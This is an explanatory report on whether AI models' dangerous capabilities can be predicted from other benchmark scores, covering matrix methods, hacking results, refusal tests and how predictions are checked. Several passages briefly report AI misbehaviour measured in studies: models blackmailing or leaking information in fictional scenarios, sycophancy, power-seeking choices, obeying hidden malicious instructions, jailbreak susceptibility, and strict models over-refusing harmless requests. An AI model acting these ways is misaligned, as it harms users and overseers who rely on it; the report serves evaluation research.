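The graph method was barely better than predicting an average. Zhao and colleagues think the neural networks probably needed more data. Their matrix has about 19,000 scores, while the recommendation systems that use these methods often have millions.

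The way Zhao and colleagues had to set up the graph method probably hurt it too. It was designed for ratings with a few fixed levels, such as one to five stars, and it treats each level as a separate type of link. They therefore rounded accuracy to 101 levels, from 0 to 100, and the network had to learn from scratch that 67 is closer to 68 than to 5. The 149 datasets scored by accuracy left about 12,900 scores for training, or roughly 127 per level. Zhao and colleagues report no result for the graph method with 80% of the scores hidden, and note that the code fails when a level is missing from the training data.

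This comparison is evidence against using that graph method on a small score matrix, but not against adding relations, because the graph contained only scores. Zhao and colleagues don't mention giving it links to developers, base models or skills.

They also tested a tensor method, which does add a kind of relation. Some of their datasets have several measures of success, such as accuracy and F1 (which combines false alarms and misses). The tensor method predicts all of them together:

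predicted score = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + …) × w + b

Here u and v are the numbers for the model and the dataset, and each measure has its own multiplier w and constant b. Apart from the constant, this is DistMult with every r value equal to w. The measure can scale the whole prediction, but it can't change which factors matter.

With 20% of the scores hidden, the tensor method's overall error was 17% higher than that of a separate matrix factorisation for each measure. With 90% hidden, it was 11% lower. The tensor method predicted F1 scores better in both cases, with an error of 10.8 points instead of 13.4 with 20% hidden, and 18.0 instead of 22.7 with 90% hidden. Only 17 of the 176 datasets have F1 scores, and the method could make up for this lack of data by using the much more common accuracy scores.

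Dangerous-capability tests are also rare, so this is the most encouraging result for them. But F1 and accuracy come from the same answers to the same questions. A laboratory protocol test and a coding test are much less related, and forcing them to share factors could make predictions worse, as it did for some of Zhao and colleagues' measures. With 20% hidden, the error for BARTScore, which measures how well a written answer matches a reference answer, rose from 0.463 to 0.563.

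### Adding facts about the models

Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing extra relations when they used model "profiles", which include each model's size, family and image-processing component. Their method learns a list of numbers for each property and adds it to the model's own list, which is similar to one round of updating a node from its neighbours.

They tried this on newly added models. When they revealed 20% of the new models' scores, the error on the rest was 0.297, compared with 0.326 for ordinary probabilistic matrix factorisation, an improvement of 9%. When they revealed 50%, the errors were 0.228 and 0.265, an improvement of 14%. The profiles may not account for all of the improvement, because the version that used them also had more flexible assumptions about the spread of the factors. For new datasets, the two versions were almost equally accurate.

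In a separate experiment that added one kind of profile at a time, model profiles helped substantially when data were limited, but dataset profiles helped only slightly. This is a problem for new hazard tests, because predictions about them would have to rely on facts about the test. Linking tests to skills chosen by experts might work better than the text and image features that Zhao and colleagues used to represent each dataset.

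The profiles helped least for models and datasets with no scores, where they were most needed. They improved predictions slightly when only the model or only the dataset was new. When both were new, the predictions were worse than using an average score.

Better profiles could improve predictions further. Zhao and colleagues also made "oracle" profiles by grouping models and datasets according to their complete results, which nobody would have in practice. These beat the realistic profiles when data were scarce, so facts about size, family and components had missed some useful similarities. A graph would need links that capture those similarities, and linking models by developer may not be enough. Even within LLaVA, a family of vision-language models, the models' rankings did not correlate strongly.

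Zhao and colleagues ran one model on 27 tasks under seven test conditions, such as adding noise to the images or asking for step-by-step reasoning. They either included the condition in the profile or treated the model under each condition as a separate model. Treating it as a separate model gave a lower error in 11 of 14 comparisons. This result is limited evidence because it comes from one model on one benchmark, but it suggests that a single adjustment for each condition is often too simple.

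Results for agents are similar. Batzner and colleagues compared two pieces of software that let a model act as an agent on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Switching from CORE-Agent to Claude Code substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another. A graph that assumed Claude Code changes every model's score by the same amount would mispredict at least one of these two versions.

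### What happens when related scores are hidden

Zeng and Papailiopoulos instead removed related results from BenchPress's training data to see whether its error rose. They repeated their test, which hides half of each model's known scores. They counted an effect as real if p was below 0.01 for both percentage error and error in points. The p value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if removing the results had no effect.

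| Results removed | p, percentage error | p, error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks in the same category | 0.832 | 0.725 |
| Models from the same developer | 0.011 | 0.094 |
| Strongly correlated benchmarks | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Strongly correlated models | below 0.001 | 0.004 |

Removing every benchmark in the target's category made no detectable difference. For example, the method could predict a mathematics score about as well without the other mathematics benchmarks, presumably because benchmarks in other categories contain much of the same information. Removing models from the same developer narrowly missed the threshold on one measure. Removing strongly correlated results clearly mattered.

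Zeng and Papailiopoulos conclude that BenchPress benefits from correlations between scores and not from category or developer information. That is true almost by design, since the method never receives a model's developer or a test's category. They removed scores, whereas a graph model would add labels, and these are different experiments. Three features of their test limit what it shows about a graph:

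- The method still had about half of each target model's scores. A developer's name may add nothing to 15 known scores but be the best available clue when there are none.
- A result above 0.01 doesn't prove that there is no effect. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that their sample may be too small to detect one, and the category test covered only 43 benchmarks.
- Removing a developer's models also shrinks the training data. OpenAI made 20 of the 84 models, so predicting one of them meant losing more than a fifth of the matrix. The p value of 0.011 could partly reflect that loss instead of any family resemblance.

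A better test would fit the same method to the same scores with and without the extra links, and compare the errors for AI models with zero, one and five known scores. It should also include a version with the links shuffled at random. If shuffled links help as much as real ones, the improvement comes from something other than the relations they represent, such as the extra flexibility of a larger graph model.

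Even a clear result on ordinary benchmarks might not apply to dangerous capabilities. Benchmarks in other categories can replace the mathematics ones because almost all benchmarks depend on general capability. They couldn't replace virology benchmarks in the same way if a developer had removed virology papers from its training data, and a link in the graph recording that decision could be very useful.

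### Graph models in AI security

A search of the literature found no published graph model that predicts untested dangerous capabilities. The search was not exhaustive, so one may exist.

The closest use found is in software security. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, built a graph network to rate the severity of known software vulnerabilities, including those in software that AI developers use. The nodes are vulnerabilities, the products they affect and the web pages that discuss them. Each vulnerability starts with numbers that represent the words in its description. The network updates these numbers using the linked products and pages, then predicts a risk score.

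To train the network, Foundjem and colleagues calculated the correct risk scores from ratings that already exist:

risk = 0.5 × base score + 0.3 × exploitability + 0.2 × impact

A vulnerability with a base score of 6.8, an exploitability of 8.6 and an impact of 6.4 has a risk of 7.26 out of 10. Anyone with the three ratings can calculate this without a network. The network would be useful for predicting the risk of a new vulnerability that nobody has rated, which is a kind of cold-start prediction. Foundjem and colleagues describe the network as a proof of concept.

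This is still far from predicting dangerous capabilities, because the network rates software flaws rather than what an AI model can do. Its target is also a formula whose weights somebody chose, so accurate predictions would show that the network had learned the formula, not that the formula measures real harm.

### Where extra links could help

A graph should be most useful for models that build on others. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model on software security data and nobody has tested the result. The new model's row in a score matrix is empty, but a graph can link it to the base model's scores. A predictor that uses the graph can also learn how much this kind of training usually raises hacking scores, but only if the graph includes earlier models tested before and after similar fine-tuning.

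Links based on shared skills could help predict results on new hazard tests. Suppose a new biology test requires finding errors in protocols and searching scientific papers, and two older tests measure those skills. Links to the older tests suggest which models should do best on the new one. They don't show how hard the new test is, so evaluators would still have to run it on a few older models.

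Links could also help evaluators choose what to test. If several hazards depend on the same skill, such as planning over many steps, a single test of that skill would improve the estimates for all of them.

### How extra links could mislead

The most serious problem is the shortage of results to learn from. The graph method that Zhao and colleagues tested did badly with about 12,900 training scores, and far fewer hazard results have been published. A network could learn from thousands of examples how developers relate to coding scores, then apply the same pattern to a hazard with almost no examples to correct it. Simple methods with few weights, such as matrix factorisation plus a short profile for each model, are a better starting point.

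Links to hazards are also a risk, because the method treats an analyst's judgement as fact. A wrong judgement, such as grouping WMDP with tests of refusal, affects every prediction that depends on the link.

Agreement between experts is only a partial safeguard against mistakes. Two security professionals checked the labels that Foundjem and colleagues gave to vulnerabilities, such as the stage of AI development where each flaw first appears. Their agreement was 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Experts would find it much harder to judge whether the ability a test measures brings someone closer to building a weapon, and those who share the same assumptions can agree and still be wrong. Analysts could record their confidence in each link and check how much the predictions change when they remove the doubtful ones.

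Near-duplicate models can also make a method look more accurate than it is. If a hidden score belongs to a model that also appears under a slightly different name, the method can copy the score listed under the other name. Zeng and Papailiopoulos merged such duplicates before fitting BenchPress, which reduced their collection from 4,493 scores to 4,177. The problem is easier to miss with a graph, because a "built on" link identifies exactly which row to copy.

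Copying is reasonable when the task is to predict a lightly modified version of a tested model. But accuracy on those versions is poor evidence of accuracy on a new generation of models, whose closest relatives are much weaker. Analysts should report the two cases separately and remove any link that nobody could have known about before the new model's release.

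## Do dangerous capabilities follow the pattern of ordinary ones?

The answer depends on the kind of test. Dangerous knowledge rises with general capability about as reliably as ordinary knowledge does. Hacking skill rises too, but in 2026 it grew faster than general benchmark scores. Refusal is only weakly related to general capability, and some kinds of bad behaviour become more common as models improve. This section draws on tests of hazards and behaviour as well as ordinary benchmarks, but several of the studies cover fewer than 30 models.

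### Knowledge questions

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety really measure general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used each model's value on the first principal component, which explained 70.8% of the variance, as its capability score. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest, scored 4.85. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark.

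One of those benchmarks was WMDP, the multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Ren and colleagues score a wrong answer as safe, which makes their correlations negative. The table below reverses the sign, so a high value means more capable models tend to answer more WMDP questions correctly.

| WMDP subject | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
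| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

These correlations are about as strong as those of an ordinary benchmark. If one component explains 70.8% of the variance in the 12 ordinary benchmarks, a typical one correlates with it at about √0.708, or 0.84. The comparison is rough because it compares rank correlations with Pearson correlations, and because the 12 benchmarks helped define the component while WMDP did not. Still, WMDP looks much like another general benchmark, so a score matrix with plenty of general results should predict it about as well as it predicts the others.

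The wide range of models raises these correlations, though. If the correlation is 0.86 over the full range, then with the same random error it would be about 0.64 among models whose capability scores are half as spread out, and about 0.39 among models with a quarter of the spread. An evaluator deciding whether to test a new frontier model is usually comparing it with close rivals, so the lower figures are more relevant.

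Developers can also break the relationship deliberately, by leaving virology papers out of the training data or by unlearning, which is further training meant to erase a model's knowledge of a subject. WMDP is used partly to measure how well unlearning works. The high correlations suggest that few of the 26 models had lost much dangerous knowledge in this way.

More recently, Jin and colleagues tested twelve models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, on 3,773 multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry. Only 304 of the questions concern specifically hazardous topics, and the rest cover the background science that a non-expert would need first. Ranking the models on the hazardous questions alone gives almost the same order as ranking them on all the questions, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

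Models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the hazardous questions than they did overall. The largest drop was 7.3 points, and one model, GPT-4o, scored 1.3 points higher. Subtracting 3.8 from each model's overall score would have predicted its score on the hazardous questions to within about 5 points. That is close to BenchPress's typical error on ordinary benchmarks, but nobody would know the 3.8-point average before running the test.

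The top of the ranking was less predictable. GPT-5.5 led on the full set and DeepSeek-V4-Pro led on the hazardous questions, while Kimi K3 fell from second to fourth. The gap between the two leaders was 1.3 points, and the standard error of a score on 304 questions is 2.6 points, so the difference may be chance. Even so, an evaluator could not reliably use general science scores to identify the most knowledgeable model, and therefore the most urgent one to test.

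The result is also weak evidence about biology, because 265 of the 304 hazardous questions are on chemistry and a model's ability can differ between the two subjects. Eight of the twelve models did better in biology than in chemistry, by as much as 2.0 units on the ability scale, and four did better in chemistry. For comparison, the best and worst models in chemistry are 5.3 units apart. A single number for scientific knowledge would miss much of the difference between subjects.

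### Hacking

There is much less evidence for agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. Zeng and Papailiopoulos include one relevant benchmark in their matrix, CyberGym, in which agents try to reproduce known security flaws in real software. CyberGym loads on the general factor in the same direction as the other 132 benchmarks, so stronger models tend to do better on it.

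CyberGym's position on the second factor is more surprising. It is among the five benchmarks with the lowest values, along with two tests of web search and two mathematics competitions. Coding benchmarks such as BigCodeBench and MBPP+ are at the opposite end. The earlier worked example of BenchPress assumed that a lean towards coding would help on a hacking test, which raised the prediction to 65. If the hacking test were linked to this factor just as strongly, but in CyberGym's direction, the same lean would lower the prediction to 51. An analyst who treated hacking as a kind of coding would then adjust the prediction in the wrong direction.

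This is only weak evidence about what hacking has in common with web search. The matrix includes benchmarks with as few as eight scores, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos calculated the factors after filling in the empty cells. Age may also explain part of the pattern. Four of the five models at the coding end are older versions of Claude, and the benchmarks at the other end include two competitions from 2026. A recent benchmark with scores from only recent models could end up at that end whatever skill it measures.

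AISI's tests show a clearer break from the general pattern. In April and May 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded the trends in its earlier hacking results. General indices of capability stayed close to their trends over the same period. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had completed half of the steps on average.

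A method that estimated hacking skill from general scores would probably have underestimated both models, but it might still have ranked them correctly. GPT-5.5 ranks first on Zeng and Papailiopoulos's general factor, so it was an obvious candidate for a strong hacker, but its general scores did not show how far above the trend it would be. The ranking helps an evaluator with a limited budget decide which model to test first, while the size of the jump matters more to a developer with a threshold.

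The cause of the jump is uncertain. Developers have trained their models heavily on software engineering, which could have raised hacking skill more than general skill. Models may also have become better at working for a long time without losing track of the task, which matters more in a 32-step attack than in an exam question. Epoch AI's main index includes so few cybersecurity benchmarks that it would not fully reflect either change. AISI named the models in these reports, so outsiders can match the results to ordinary benchmark scores, but a few models are not enough to estimate a correlation.

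### When every model scores zero

Until Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack, a column recording only whether each model had finished would have contained only zeros, as in the invented cyber range example earlier. Nobody could use those zeros to predict which model would pass first. This floor problem is worst for the most dangerous capabilities, because evaluators design tests of them to be beyond current models.

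A run of failures is consistent with very different levels of difficulty. Suppose three models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 each attempt a test ten times and always fail. Under the item response formula with a discrimination of 1, the chance that all thirty attempts fail is 48% if the test's difficulty is 5 and 96% if it is 8, so the data can't rule out either difficulty. A new model with an ability of 4 would pass 27% of its attempts if the difficulty is 5 and 2% if it is 8.

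Multiple-choice questions have a floor too, at the score a model would get by guessing. Jin and colleagues calculate each question's difficulty from p, the share of models that answer it correctly:

b = ln((1 − p) / (p − 0.25))

If four of the twelve models answer a question correctly, its difficulty is 2.1. If three do, the share of correct answers, p, is 0.25, which is what guessing would give on a question with four options, and the formula divides by zero. Jin and colleagues replace p with 0.251 here, which makes the difficulty 6.6. A question that no model answers correctly gets the same difficulty. Jin and colleagues keep these questions in the test, but their estimated difficulties depend more on the replacement value than on the questions themselves.

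The first success only partly solves the problem. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explains that when a question perfectly separates the models that pass it from those that fail, the best-fitting curve becomes a vertical step and the estimated discrimination grows without limit. This happens when only the strongest model passes. One result then leads to the prediction that every stronger model will pass and every weaker one will fail.

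The usual remedy is to add assumptions that pull extreme estimates back towards typical values. The study tested this by splitting its models into two halves and fitting the method to each half. Of the questions in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the 25 with the highest discrimination in the first half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the second. With the added assumptions, they kept 68%. The study also removed every question on which all the models had the same result. This makes sense when shortening a test, but when testing for hazards, the removed questions could be the ones that matter next.

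Tests on which every model scores zero are also easy to predict, so including many of them in an average would lower a method's reported error without making it better at predicting the first time a model passes. This fits Zeng and Papailiopoulos's finding that benchmarks with widely spread scores are harder to predict, since all-zero scores have no spread.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The floor problem is related to an older debate about whether abilities emerge without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on some arithmetic problems, and scores rose sharply from that size. Such an ability can't be predicted by extrapolating the scores of smaller models.

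*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. If an answer counts only when every digit is right, steady improvement on each digit produces a sudden rise in the score. The same answers showed steady improvement when scored with partial credit.

The same arithmetic applies to a long attack. The table assumes that a model has the same chance of success on each of 32 steps and that the first failure ends the run.

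| Chance of success per step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

An evaluator who runs each model ten times and records only whether it finishes would probably see no successes at 80% or 90%, then many at 98%. The average number of steps completed rises much more steadily and provides a warning from the first row. Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average, a warning that the column of zeros would have hidden.

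Real attacks are less regular than those in the table. Under the table's assumptions, a model that averages 16 steps should finish about one run in five, but Opus 4.6 had not finished a run when Mythos Preview did. This could be bad luck, since there were only a few attempts, or some of the later steps could be much harder than the early ones. In that case, average progress can make a model seem closer to finishing than it is, so it would help to record the step at which each run fails.

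Giving partial credit does not remove every jump in performance. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model's training error fell below a certain value, even when they used smooth measures of success. Their experiments used ordinary benchmarks and fairly small models. Even where the skill behind a dangerous capability improves smoothly, success at real attacks can still jump, because an attacker usually needs the whole attack to work. Smooth measures help an evaluator anticipate that jump.

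### Refusal and other behaviour

Tests of propensity fit the general pattern worst. Ren and colleagues measured several propensities. In the table below, a positive correlation means that more capable models behave better.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| GCG | Resistance to computer-generated strings that defeat refusals | −0.28 |
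| Human jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts people wrote to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
| TAP | Resistance to prompts that another model refines | −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful, power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS is the exception because it tests knowledge of ethics rather than behaviour, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring. BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, supports the warning. Scores on its ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that there isn't enough information, correlate with capability at −0.37, while scores on the versions that supply the missing information correlate at 0.77. This may help explain why Ai2 found that BBQ depended more on reasoning than on safety.

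Tests of behaviour can predict each other even when they correlate weakly with capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* is the largest analysis of how such tests relate, covering eight benchmarks and up to 192 models. It estimated every model's ability on each benchmark, then looked for factors in the 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. In *Safetywashing*, one component explained 70.8% of the variance for ordinary benchmarks, although principal components tend to give higher figures than factor analysis.

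The first factor is how strictly a model refuses. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, correlates with them at between −0.67 and −0.77. Strict models tend to refuse both kinds of request. This trade-off helps prediction, because a correlation of −0.7 reduces uncertainty as much as one of 0.7. But averaging the three scores would mostly cancel out the trade-off, and a model could raise its score on two of the tests by refusing more of everything.

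The second factor, which the study calls truthfulness, links TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should refuse. It is almost uncorrelated with the first factor (0.01). The third, called contextual harm, links AdvBench with a test of health-related requests and has a 0.65 correlation with refusal strictness. Each of these two factors rests on just two benchmarks, and a different check supports only two factors in total.

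The scoring methods could explain some of this structure, because each group uses a different type of judge. The four benchmarks in the first group use a language model to judge the answers, the two in the second use smaller specialised scoring models, and the two in the third search the answers for particular strings of text. If judges of one type make similar mistakes, those mistakes would produce correlations between benchmarks regardless of how the tested models behaved. Scoring all eight benchmarks with the same judge would show how much of the structure remains.

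There is even less evidence for agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks that measure different aspects of safety. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if an agent's recorded actions are unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the information it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks.

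Across seven models, correctly recognising harmless records on R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. This is expected by chance, because the rank correlation between two unrelated rankings of n models has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. Even the larger sample does not rule out a relationship, because the correlation ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 when one developer at a time was left out.

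A matrix method fitted to the first seven models would treat the trade-off as real and use it to predict the other eleven.

The same answers from the same models can also look closely tied to general capability or almost independent of it, depending on the score. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how many of its alarms are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. F1 correlates with MMLU at 0.76, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognises correlates with MMLU at only 0.16.

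AgentHarm has the opposite weakness, since an agent that tries to do something harmful and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model in the comparison, scored as the safest of the 18 models, at 0.89, but it recognised only 4% of the harmless records on R-Judge. Its high AgentHarm score may be partly due to incompetence. If so, a more capable model with the same propensities would look less safe.

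AgentHarm scores do predict results on one other test. Wang and colleagues found that, across 19 models, they had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of jailbreak resistance after adjusting for general knowledge. The uncertainty is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. Still, predicting one refusal test from another is more promising than predicting it from general scores, which had a correlation of only 0.08 with the jailbreak test in the original models.

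That jailbreak test initially couldn't separate 11 of the 22 models, because all 11 refused every request under its single jailbreak prompt. Averaging over three prompts left no model with a perfect score, and the correlation with AgentHarm rose from 0.50 to 0.72. Harder variants of a refusal test can reveal differences between models that an easier version misses, much as partial credit does for a hacking test.

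General capability even had opposite relationships with different outcomes. Models with higher knowledge scores completed more ordinary customer-service tasks (correlation 0.60) but behaved worse in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information (−0.44). In an expanded group of 40 models, the second correlation weakened to −0.16, and the data are not sufficient to determine which figure is closer to the truth. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the customer-service test with the extra models.

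Knowing who developed a model seems to help more in predicting its behaviour than its ordinary skills. Removing a developer's other models had no clear effect on BenchPress's predictions of ordinary scores. But Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores behaved differently depending on who made them. After adjusting for capability, differences between developers accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in the blackmail and leaking scenarios and over half in the jailbreak test. These shares are rough because each developer contributed only a few models.

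Jin and colleagues found a similar split over 41 months of releases. Knowledge of biology and chemistry rose within every family of models, while resistance to manipulation diverged between families. A model's resistance could also vary between subjects in ways its knowledge didn't explain. Claude Opus 4 scored 97.0 out of 100 for resisting manipulation on biology and 82.0 on chemistry, although its knowledge of chemistry was stronger. Only three of the twelve models were more resistant in the subject where their knowledge was stronger.

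Up to 78.6% of a model's replies in the manipulation test were empty, probably because a filter in the company's service blocked them. Jin and colleagues count an empty reply as a successful defence, so some of the apparent refusals did not come from the models. A company can change its filter without retraining the model, so a refusal score can become out of date while every capability score in the same row stays correct.

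## How are the predictions checked?

Researchers check a method by hiding some scores and having the method predict them, and the difficulty of the check depends on which scores they hide. A method can pass an easy check and still fail on the problem an evaluator faces. The results below come from ordinary benchmarks, so for dangerous capabilities they mainly show which checks are worth running.

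### Four ways to hide scores

The easiest way to check predictions is to hide known scores at random and predict them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores to measure BenchPress's median error, which was 4.63 points. This tests how well a method fills scattered gaps, like Birch's missing lab protocol score in the first invented table.

Hiding most of a model's scores makes a harder test, and it matches the case of a new model with only a few results. *SimBA* (2025), for example, sets aside 20% of the models, reveals their scores on a small group of datasets, and predicts their scores on the rest. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid three quarters of each model's scores instead of half, BenchPress's error rose by more than chance would explain.

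Both designs let the method learn from models released after the one it is predicting. An evaluator with a new model can train the method only on older ones, so a stricter design does the same. To test how much release dates matter, Zeng and Papailiopoulos revealed three scores for each model in the newest third of their matrix and predicted the rest, training once on only the oldest third and once on only the middle third. Training on the middle third gave more accurate predictions (p = 0.002). A random split is easy partly because the training data always includes models from the target's own period.

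The hardest check hides all of a test's scores, as if nobody had run it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos came close to this by hiding half of a benchmark's scores and then deleting three quarters of the rest, which left only two scores for a benchmark with 16. The error rose clearly, and two scores are still much better than none. Zhou and colleagues left out whole benchmarks when they tested their demand ratings, and their predictions became less accurate.

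### Why results can look too good

Leakage means that a method has information during the check that it would not have in real use. The near-duplicate models mentioned earlier are a common source, and a few of them can change the result a lot. If the method can copy three in ten hidden scores from a duplicate, and the median error on the other seven is 6 points, the overall median will be about 3 points. (This assumes an exponential distribution of errors.)

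Tests can be near-duplicates too. Two benchmarks in the BenchPress matrix, LongFact-Concepts and LongFact-Objects, correlate at 0.997. Predicting one from the other is a fair check if an evaluator will have one of the results in practice, but a secret hazard test may have no near-duplicate to predict it from.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose their probe benchmarks on the same data they used to measure the error, which causes another kind of leakage. Suppose 100 sets of probes all have a true error of 4.5 points, and each measured error is off by about 0.2 points at random. The lowest measured error will then be about 4.0 points. *SimBA* avoids this problem by choosing its datasets using only the training models and then measuring the error on the other models.

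### Predicting newly released models

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GPT-5.1 in November 2025. For each one, they trained BenchPress only on the 23 to 59 models released earlier. They then gave it one, five or ten of the new model's scores, chosen at random, and had it predict the others.

The reported errors fall quickly as BenchPress gets more scores. However, as with the probe benchmarks, the revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. The typical model in the test has 34 known scores. If ten are revealed, ten of its 34 errors are zero, and the reported median falls between the 7th and 8th smallest errors on the 24 unrevealed scores. The last column below estimates the median error on the unrevealed scores alone, again assuming an exponential distribution.

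| Scores revealed | Reported median error | Position among the real errors | Estimated median of the real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 points | 48th percentile | 9.6 points |
| 5 | 4.83 points | 41st percentile | 6.3 points |
| 10 | 2.57 points | 29th percentile | 5.2 points |

The results for individual models support this correction. Grok 3 Beta has only 21 known scores, so with ten revealed, its reported error of 0.5 points is the smallest of its 11 real errors. With ten scores revealed, the seven models with 25 or fewer known scores all have reported errors between 0.5 and 1.8 points, while the three models with 65 or more have errors between 4.2 and 5.7. With one score revealed, the two groups were about equally hard to predict. Revealing five scores still helps a lot, but the improvement from five to ten is probably much smaller than it looks.

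The test is also easier than a real forecast because Zeng and Papailiopoulos filtered the training data by when each model was released, not by when its scores were published. If somebody ran an older model on a new benchmark in 2026, that score could help predict a model from 2025. The filter may also contain an error, since the number of training models for each target suggests that the data used to predict GPT-5 included GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which OpenAI released on the same day as GPT-5.

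Newer models are also not always stronger, and the 27 include several small, cheap ones. With one known score, the error was 4.3 points for GPT-5 nano, the lowest of all, and 14.0 points for GPT-5, the second highest. One pair of models proves little, but evaluators looking for dangerous capabilities care most about models like GPT-5.

### When the new model is better than all the old ones

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studied the related problem of predicting a model's score on a benchmark from its answers to 50 of the questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) treats this and filling in missing scores in a model-by-test table as separate lines of research, but both methods rely on patterns learned from other models.

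Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. The simplest baseline is the model's average on 50 random questions, which uses no results from other models. A second baseline uses the same questions but predicts the full score with a regression fitted to other models' results.

The first test used randomly chosen training and target models. The harder test used the weakest half of the models for training and the strongest 30% as targets. The table shows average errors in points.

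| Method | Random targets, 50 questions | Stronger targets, 50 questions | Stronger targets, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Principal components | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Item response theory with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Corrected average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression was one of the best methods when the target models were chosen at random, but about three times worse than the plain average when they were stronger. Using four times as many questions barely helped, because the error came from the relationship the regression had fitted to weak models. The principal components method, which treats the task as matrix completion, failed in the same way.

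To explain the difference, Zhang and colleagues measured how similar each target was to the training models. Two models are similar if they get the same questions right and wrong more often than their scores alone would produce. For example, two models that each score 80% would agree on 68% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, which is halfway between 68% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Almost every method made larger errors on less similar targets. The plain average did not, since it doesn't use other models.

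The corrected average, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), uses other models' answers only to adjust for luck in the choice of questions. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of 50 questions drawn at random from a benchmark of 1,000. A regression trained on other models' answers predicts 58% for those 50 questions and 54% for the other 950. The 50 questions were probably easier than average, so the estimate drops by 95% of the 4-point difference, to 56.2%. If the regression is useless, its predictions for the two groups will tend to be about the same, so the correction will be small.

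Zhang and colleagues conclude that doubling the number of random questions beats every method. Their averages support this for stronger targets, where 100 random questions gave an error of 3.1 points and AIPW with 50 gave 4.0. For random targets, however, the regression with 50 questions did better, with an error of 2.9 points compared with 3.3 for 100 random questions. For a model that may be the strongest yet, running even a small random part of a hazard test looks safer than relying on other models' results. That requires access to the test and the model, and some agentic hazard tests have only a few tasks to sample from.

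### Why a median error says little about hazards

In the invented example below, a model crosses the threshold if it scores at least 60 on a cyber test.

| Model | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fir | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Hazel | 13 | 15 | 2 |
| Juniper | 26 | 22 | 4 |
| Larch | 22 | 27 | 5 |
| Maple | 34 | 33 | 1 |
| Oak | 45 | 38 | 7 |
| Pine | 41 | 44 | 3 |
| Rowan | 55 | 49 | 6 |
| Willow | 52 | 74 | 22 |

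The median error is 4 points, slightly better than BenchPress's, but the predictor wrongly places Willow, the only model that crosses the threshold, below it. The median doesn't show how serious this miss is, because it would be 4 whether Willow's error were 5 points or 50. The number of correct verdicts doesn't show the problem either. The predictor is right about eight of the nine models, but predicting that no model will ever cross would give the same score.

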